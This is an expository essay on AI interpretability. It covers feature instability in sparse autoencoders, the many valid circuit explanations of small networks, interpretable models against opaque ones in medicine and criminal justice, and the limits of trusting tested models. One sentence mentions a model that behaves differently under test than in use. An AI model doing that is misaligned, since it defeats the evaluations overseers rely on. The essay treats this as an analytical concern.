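The last row matters most because researchers usually answer Rudin's objection with interventions. In this test, they replace some of the features active on "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The near-random features performed as well on this test as the normal ones.

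Interventions may still be evidence, for two reasons. First, the test uses training to choose which features to swap, so it can find a useful combination among tens of thousands of arbitrary ones. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Dallas was harder to pass by luck, because the labels "Texas" and "California" determined both which features to change and what the new answer should be. Second, the near-random directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which left a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variation reproduced fell to 0.58. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

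### Different starts, different features

Even a feature that passes all these tests may not appear if someone trains the autoencoder again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature from one run with its best counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

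Two runs on a small Pythia model shared 42% of about 32,000 features. Two runs on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average run's features had no counterpart in any other run. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who had only the second run might never have learned that the model represented those citations.

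These results weaken the hope of a complete list of the features a model uses. Paulo and Belrose suggest instead treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". The instability varies, however. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent features. Longer training increased the overlap, while longer lists of features reduced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can function well without having reproducible features.

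Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but as groups they cover the same directions from run to run. Similarly, two surveyors could record different numbers for the same tree, one measuring north and east and the other northeast and northwest, and still agree about where it stands. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, different runs often find the same structure and divide it up differently, so the structure belongs to the model but some of the named features depend on the run.

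### Eighty-five circuits for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations can fit one network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inner layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, each with different steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

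Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two procedures and looked for places in the network that matched their steps, even after interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

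A single neuron can have several correct readings. Suppose a neuron's value is the sum of the two inputs, each 0 or 1, so it is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts any value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If the cut-off is 1.5, it computes AND. Both readings agree with every value the neuron takes.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

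Some of these explanations may be less incompatible than they appear. The neuron in the example counts how many inputs are 1, and both the OR reading and the AND reading follow from that. Méloux and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no steps, so they could not give this better description. They accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but think anyone who believes this should demonstrate it. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will help much, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

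*Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026) found cases in which the smallest circuit was unique. It examined how GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Each model's attention is divided among 144 components called heads. In each of the five other models, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the information that the task required. No pair was enough in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads.

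The study also trained 30 small networks to track whether they had received an odd or even number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but by the study's criterion the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences are between networks, not between researchers' descriptions of the same network. An explanation of one network could therefore predict every answer another gives and still be wrong about how the second one works.

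### More than one true account

Several explanations of one network can all be true if they describe it at different levels. An engineer can describe a microprocessor by the program it runs, its logic gates or the voltages in its transistors. All three descriptions can be true, and someone who knew only one would understand the chip less well than someone who knew them all. Similarly, the network that adds numbers on clocks can be described in terms of angles or weights. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different procedures or locate the procedure in different parts of the network.

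Experiments can settle some of these conflicts. If one explanation implies that changing a certain neuron will reverse the network's answer and another implies that it won't, a researcher can change the neuron and see. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment, it is hard to say what would make one right and the other wrong. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe motion with different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

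Explanations are hard to choose between when they agree on the experiments people have run but might differ on others. The 45,000 explanations of the XOR network all passed the field's usual tests, so those tests were too weak to distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to include evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter.

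How much this matters depends on what someone wants to do. An engineer who wants to change one answer can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of her change. A safety auditor who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs more, because if several circuits can each produce it, she could correctly describe one and switch it off, and the model could still have the ability.

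## Must accuracy be given up for a model people can read?

Researchers would not have to choose between rival explanations if they used an interpretable model, which people can follow directly. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. Statisticians in one start from a simple model of how the data arose, while those in the other accept any algorithm that predicts well, however complicated. Breiman favoured the second and thought that accuracy and simplicity generally conflicted.

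David Gunning expressed the same belief in his DARPA chart. The insurer in Bornstein's essay acted on it by accepting a less accurate model that it could understand. But Bornstein does not say how much accuracy the company lost, and its choice between two models does not show that no readable model would have been as accurate as the one it rejected. A study of hospital patients gives better evidence because it compares several kinds of model on the same people.

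### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which saves money and is safer for people who don't need a hospital bed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Bornstein wrote in Nautilus that the models predicted severe complications, but they predicted death.

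Neural networks were the most accurate. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one set of patients the networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each variable a single weight. On another set they were only about 0.02 ahead.

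The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule still matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked very well. Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 5% with it, while 11% of other patients die. The records would show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the others, so a model would learn that asthma lowers the risk. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would then deny patients with asthma the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

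The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not find out what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

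### One curve per variable

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the two datasets with a generalised additive model. Logistic regression gives each variable one weight, so the risk score can only rise or fall steadily as the variable increases. An additive model gives each variable a curve of any shape and adds up the results:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

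probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The curve for age contributes −0.27 up to the age of 50, 0 at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. The curve for temperature contributes at least 1 for a fever above 41.5°C. If all the other curves contribute 0, an 86-year-old with such a fever scores at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of about 30% or more, and a 40-year-old without a fever scores −2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47, a risk of about 8%. A doctor can look up each contribution on a graph and see which ones matter most for a given patient.

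The model had 46 variables. Caruana and colleagues also included ten pairs of variables whose effects depend on each other, and drew each pair as a heat map. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest were at the highest risk, while among the others risk rose with age, a difference that separate curves for age and cancer could not represent.

The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but its graphs made the pattern visible. A doctor can remove the asthma curve, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, patterns the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had been treated earlier and more aggressively, and they recommended investigating before anyone used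 the model.

This did not reduce accuracy. The table gives AUC for predicting deaths from pneumonia and, in a second, much larger dataset, which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, so people cannot easily follow them.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
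| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table omits the 1990s neural networks, but they beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which puts them at roughly 0.86 on the pneumonia data. The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, confirms that the additive model was as accurate as the best of these networks. The researchers had chosen between an accurate model and a readable one because nobody had yet built a model that was both.

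The second dataset had 3,956 variables, and its model had more than 4,000 curves and heat maps, which is more than anyone would read. Caruana and colleagues therefore sorted them by how much each contributed to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% chance of returning to the hospital, the largest contributions came from the number of earlier stays, including 19 in the past 12 months. The model is readable only in a limited sense, because in Lipton's terms a person can follow the decision about this patient but cannot simulate the whole model.

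A readable model also helps only if someone recognises its mistakes. The mistake in the asthma curve was easy to spot because every doctor knew the curve was wrong. The risk predicted by the same model also jumps at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the jump arose because doctors treat people over 85 differently or was an accident of the data.

### Four lines against 130 factors

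Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that Gunning's chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also asks which algorithms one would compare to make such a chart. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would mostly measure 34 years of progress.

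Her claim is strongest for structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She writes that on such data there is often no significant difference between complex and simple models once the variables are well prepared. Breiman had himself observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple, and choosing that one sacrifices almost no accuracy.

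Rudin also argues that the usual comparison treats the dataset as fixed. In practice, people look at a model's results, find problems in the data and try again, which they can do better with a model they can read. In the pneumonia study, for example, the curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and the researchers found that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated all of these as normal, and the database stored them as 0. Rudin had a similar experience when she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, from data that included cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. When the data were left unchanged, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more, and the most accurate models she and her colleagues found were simple ones.

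Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS, working from records in Broward County, Florida, produced this model to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
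3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 45-year-old with three prior offences reaches the last line, so the prediction is no arrest. With a fourth offence, the third line applies and the prediction becomes arrest. According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS make each kind of mistake at similar rates on the Broward County data.

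Anyone who reads the list can also object to it. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. A judge who found that unjust or implausible would know which line to challenge. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The length of its form also causes errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, and their mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

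The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. In Burrell's terms, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, so matching its accuracy does not show that a rule list can match a deep network. Rudin relies on other studies to support that claim. They found that interpretable machine learning predicts re-arrest about as accurately as standard machine learning.

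Simple models can be hard to find. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest total of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are computationally hard in general, and checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe even for a fairly small dataset. The program's designers proved theorems that let it rule out most lists without checking them, and the program found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

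By 2018 Rudin had worked on many problems in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding an important decision that needed a completely opaque model. These are mostly problems with meaningful variables, so her experience is weaker evidence about other kinds of problems. She suggests requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The insurer would then have known how much accuracy it was giving up, and whether more work on the simpler model could have closed the gap.

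### When the variables mean nothing

Opaque models beat simple ones by a wide margin on images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. But she thinks some forms of it can be built into image models without losing accuracy. Giving each variable its own curve would not work. An additive model of AlexNet's photographs would have 150,528 curves, one for each colour value. One might show how the redness of a point near the top left affects the probability of "cat". If the cat moved slightly to the right, a different set of points would show it. None of the curves would mean anything, and the model would recognise cats badly, because no point carries much information on its own.

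Complex models can also do better on tabular data. On the first pneumonia dataset, neural networks beat logistic regression by 0.09, a large difference for doctors deciding whom to send home. A better readable method might have closed most of that gap, but Caruana and colleagues tested theirs only on the dataset where the networks' lead was small. On their hospital-return data, boosted trees beat the best additive model by 0.0002. There is good evidence that readable models can match opaque ones on the tables people have tried, but the result may not hold for other tables.

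A network that works with images or language has to build its own meaningful variables, so researchers who want a readable model must influence which variables it builds.

### Concepts inside the network

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that bases its answer on concepts people have chosen. The first part of the network turns the input into a score for each concept, and the second predicts the answer from these scores alone. In the original version, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the second part is a weighted sum.

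Suppose the task is to recognise kingfishers, and the score is 3 × blue back + 2 × long beak − 4 × webbed feet. If the network gives a photograph 0.9 for the blue back, 0.8 for the beak and 0.1 for the feet, the total is 2.7 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 3.9. A birdwatcher who knows nothing about neural networks can see that the beak is short and change 0.8 to 0, which lowers the total to 2.3.

Training such a model requires examples labelled with every concept as well as the answer. The first part of the network also remains opaque, so the birdwatcher can see that the network found a long beak but not how it found one. And the concept scores may contain information that their names don't suggest, a problem called concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender.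 The arithmetic still shows exactly how the score affects the answer, but someone who reads the label will misunderstand the reason.

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, applied this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it released in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input context, to concepts people understand and to its training data. To train the model, the company first built software that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections.

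Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer. Just before it produces a token, an extra component rewrites its internal list of numbers as a sum of three parts:

score for a token = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The 33,000 concepts are the labelled ones. The model learns three times as many unlabelled concepts on its own, and the remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture. These three parts add up exactly, so a concept's contribution doesn't have to be estimated afterwards, whereas with a sparse autoencoder it would.

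Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts, including unlabelled ones, account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a score. If a token's score of 10 consists of 3 from "Mediterranean cuisine", 5 from unlabelled concepts and 2 from the remainder, the measure is 80%, although people have names for only 30%. So the 88% does not measure how much of the model's output people can explain. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the whole model is understandable. The extra component contains about 4% of the parameters, and the steps by which the other 96% compute "Mediterranean cuisine" are as obscure as those in any other language model.

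*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, raised the further doubt that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable without the concepts really affecting its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this, because a labelled concept that contributes 3 points to a score does affect the output. But the model could still use that concept to carry unrelated information, which is the leakage problem again. Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by often replacing the model's concept scores with the correct labels during training.

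The published comparison makes it hard to tell how much the concepts reduce the model's ability. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, reports an average score of 51.6 for Steerling-8B on seven standard tests, and averages between 48.2 and 67.3 for six open models of similar size. All six used at least twice as much computation in training, and one used about 16 times as much, so we cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training.

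Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller models, which they trained both with and without the concept component. They conclude that the component lowers accuracy by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale up. The trend comes from models trained with far less computation than Steerling-8B, so the claim that the loss stays small in the largest models is a forecast. The smallest models were also at an unusual disadvantage, because the component would make up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters.

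When Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder to force every prediction through the concepts, the model's performance fell so much that they kept the remainder, which is direct evidence that the trade-off exists here. Adding a concept's direction to the model's activations was also a clumsy way to control its output. After the main training run, this method expressed the chosen concept more strongly than a written instruction did, but the text was much worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active. They later added a training phase to address this.

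### Networks with few connections

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks mixed features when they had too few neurons to keep them apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model's steps themselves readable by allowing each neuron only a few connections, which discouraged this mixing.

They trained transformers to predict Python code. Each time training adjusted the weights, they kept the largest ones in each matrix and set the rest to 0. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights in the sparsest models was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, and a researcher can trace each connection by hand.

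To test whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the model depended on them.

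In one task the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then writes a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

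Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that long lists should defeat this method. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which could fall below the threshold. When they tried long nested lists, the model wrote one bracket where it needed two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation led the researchers to a failure they had not yet seen, which is strong evidence for it.

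They also used a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on punctuation in code, worked less well. Researchers might therefore be able to keep an efficient opaque model and read a sparse counterpart, but they would again have to show that the counterpart matches the original.

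*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary language model. This brings sparse models closer to Lipton's standard of decomposability.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match ordinary models in efficiency or the leading models in ability. They have also struggled to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is roughly the size of AlexNet.

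The researchers' successes were on easy cases. They chose three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. In harder tasks, neurons again did several jobs at once.

### What the cost depends on

A model that learns from data does not have to be opaque. When the data is a table with meaningful columns, a hospital or court that chooses an opaque model should be able to show how much accuracy it gains, and there may be no gain. Depth does not make a network opaque either, since people can follow the quotation-mark circuit through several layers of a transformer. This fits Søgaard's view that size is the main cause of opacity.

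Nobody has yet built a fully readable language model that performs as well as the best opaque ones. More efficient training might make one possible if the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. But Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A sparse version of such a model would have clear parts and connections, but its circuits could still be too large for anyone to follow.

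## Can a decision be trusted when nobody can explain it?

If the most capable models remain too large for people to follow, a hospital that wants to use one has to decide whether a good record is enough reason to rely on it. Zachary Lipton thought in 2015 that it could be, writing that researchers with enormous datasets could "place faith in empirical success" (quoted by Bornstein in Nautilus).

In KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), Lipton pointed out that anyone can measure how accurately a model diagnoses diabetes, however opaque it is. People often turn to machine learning because no simple rule works well enough, so they should not be surprised if a model that works has no short summary. In KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015), he defended testing against researchers who wanted mathematical guarantees. A human editor is far more useful than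 a spell-checker that is guaranteed to catch certain mistakes, even though the editor may miss some of them. Guarantees also usually cover the worst case, which real data may never contain, while tests on new data measure the typical case.

Lipton's argument is a good one for preferring tests to theorems about how models learn. But it does not show that tests can replace knowledge of what a particular model has learned, which is a different kind of evidence from either.

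### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for over half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued from such cases that medicine should judge opaque models as it judges drugs, by carefully testing whether they work.

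Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If an opaque model misses 5 cancers in 100 and a readable one misses 10, choosing the readable one leaves five more patients undiagnosed. Some writers therefore call a preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to this charge.

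The comparison with drugs depends on what kind of test the model has passed. A drug trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so it can show that the drug caused an improvement. A high score on stored records shows only that the model's answers matched the labels. London allows for this by calling for trials that compare models with standard care, approval only for the tasks on which a model has proved accurate, and continued checks afterwards. Aspirin is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas an X-ray model's input varies with each hospital's machines and practices.

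The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in "Against Interpretability" (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and may have other ways to achieve that goal. A bank can compare its refusal rates for men and women without knowing how its model works. This is often the better check, but it covers only the groups someone thought to compare.

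### What makes a process reliable

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain in more detail why a record could justify belief. They accept Humphreys's point that people can't follow every step of many computations, but argue that people can still have good reason to believe the results. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from an unreliable machine doesn't make another good one likely.

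Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They list four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable:

- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree;
- the history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which is fairly weak evidence by itself.

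They add a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks. Anyone who relies on one of these sources must also have reasons to think it reliable. A simulation of Schelling's segregation model, for instance, is only as good as the random-number generator that places the coins. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

Their account fits simulations better than neural networks. A programmer who simulates the weather starts from equations and can check the program against them, but nobody has equations for recognising pneumonia. An engineer can verify that the code trains a network as intended, but that doesn't show the network has learned the right thing. Agreement between differently built networks is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same data, because they may share its flaws. Trust in a network therefore rests mainly on validation and history.

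### Three thousand passes

Suppose a model handles 3,000 independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. To show in the same way that it is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million cases. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 X-rays of 300 patients are weaker evidence than one X-ray each of 3,000 patients.

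This result applies only to the population the cases came from. Suppose the model fails on every patient with a certain implant, and 1 patient in 10,000 at the test hospital has one. A test on 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including nobody with the implant, and the model then passes. The tester's conclusion is correct, because the failure rate at that hospital is only 0.01%. But at a specialist clinic where one patient in five has the implant, the same model fails on 20% of patients.

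Using a model can change the population. Lipton notes that people can improve their credit scores by repeatedly asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them better at repaying loans. Tests are also weaker evidence about a model that behaves differently under test than in use.

Understanding can apply to cases the data don't cover. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call output a "naked prediction" when it comes with no account of what is happening in the world. A physicist who has worked out gravity from the motions in our solar system can apply it unchanged to another one, but a model that has only learned to predict our planets' positions gives no reason to expect that it will work there. Hooker and Hooker accept that, with enough data, naked predictions could become as accurate as those of a true theory. Defenders of testing and their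 critics therefore disagree mostly about how often the tests cover the conditions in which people will use a model.

### A circuit that worked in one place

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The software rearranged the components thousands of times until the circuit did the task almost perfectly. Nautilus describes this method as similar to those that train deep networks.

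The resulting circuit used fewer components than any human engineer would have. Several of them had no physical connection to the rest, but the circuit did not work properly without them. Thompson found that the circuit depended on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. The disconnected ones affected the others by slightly changing the electric fields around them. Engineers usually guard against such effects because they are unpredictable. When Thompson copied the layout to another batch of components, or even changed the room's temperature, the circuit failed completely.

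Three thousand trials with the original components at the original temperature would have revealed no problem, but they would have justified trusting the circuit only under those conditions.

### A bed instead of a window

Dhruv Batra's group studied a network that answered questions about photographs of rooms, such as whether a window had drapes. After training, it was about as accurate as the best humans. Because it took in each picture patch by patch, the group could see which parts it had used to answer.

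When asked about drapes, the network looked first at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, without looking for a window. This was probably because windows with drapes in the training photographs were often in bedrooms. The network's search is stronger evidence of how it reached its answer than a heat map drawn afterwards, because the answer could not depend on a window the network had never processed.

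A high score can hide such a shortcut. If 95% of the bedrooms in a test set have drapes, a network that reports drapes whenever it finds a bed will be correct for 95% of those bedrooms. In a hostel where most bedrooms have blinds instead, it will be wrong for most of them.

### The hospital instead of the disease

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) trained similar networks to find out what such networks learn.

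Their first dataset imitated the ones those groups had used. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between these sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with lungs.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. One was the networks' complexity, but simpler models did no better. The other was that some infected patients in Spain had normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

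Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the body's left and right sides. The style of these markers differed between the sources. The maps alone would be weak evidence, because they came from an extension of Integrated Gradients, a method that Bilodeau and colleagues found to be about as bad as guessing on images.

So DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to alter the X-rays too. They swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect when swapped. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied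 the odds by about 700. These results show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but because they come from individual images, they do not measure how much the networks did so in general.

In an announcement, the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, went further and said that the models ignored clinically significant signs. According to the paper itself, such signs accounted for a minority of the networks' performance.

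The test on Spanish images exposed the problem, but it could not reveal shortcuts that work in both places. In both datasets, patients' positions differed in similar ways between positive and negative images. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could get some answers right just by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that even a good result at a second hospital may not show that a network is detecting the disease.

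### Someone has to suspect the shortcut

Better testing could have caught all three failures. Thompson discovered his circuit's weakness by copying it, photographs of bedrooms with bare windows would have revealed the drapes network's flaw, and images from other hospitals did reveal the flaws in the X-ray networks. A defender of testing can fairly say that the original tests were poor. Researchers can also test a model at another hospital without having a theory about markers or shoulders.

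But testers can't try every combination of conditions. If 20 conditions could matter, such as a particular type of X-ray machine or style of marker, and each is either present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Testing 3,000 cases of each would take more than 3 billion cases. Testers therefore need some idea of what might go wrong to choose which combinations to try.

The same problem affects searches for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one suspected shortcut, such as differences in sharpness between positive and negative images. They found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one collection of COVID-19 X-rays but found neither of those shortcuts in three others, which medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts for which nobody had built a detector.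 According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, collecting more X-rays may not help either, and shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs.

Inspecting a model can suggest what to test. The bed surprised Batra's group, so they probably would not have thought to collect pictures of bedrooms with bare windows beforehand. Inspection can also fail, because an explanation may be wrong or nobody may recognise what it shows. It is most useful when a researcher then tests the suspicion, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it keeps people from ensuring that a model works on new patients, or from combining its output well with a doctor's judgement.

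### Arora's two limits

Sanjeev Arora told Bornstein that two problems might set hard limits on what machines can do if people can't interpret them. The first was composability. A self-driving car makes many decisions on a journey, and if it crashes, the network can't efficiently learn which one was responsible. Engineers who build a system from parts they understand can adjust the part that doesn't suit its surroundings. The second was domain adaptability, the ability to use knowledge from one setting in another. Arora said a network trained to parse formal text such as Wikipedia could fail completely on Twitter.

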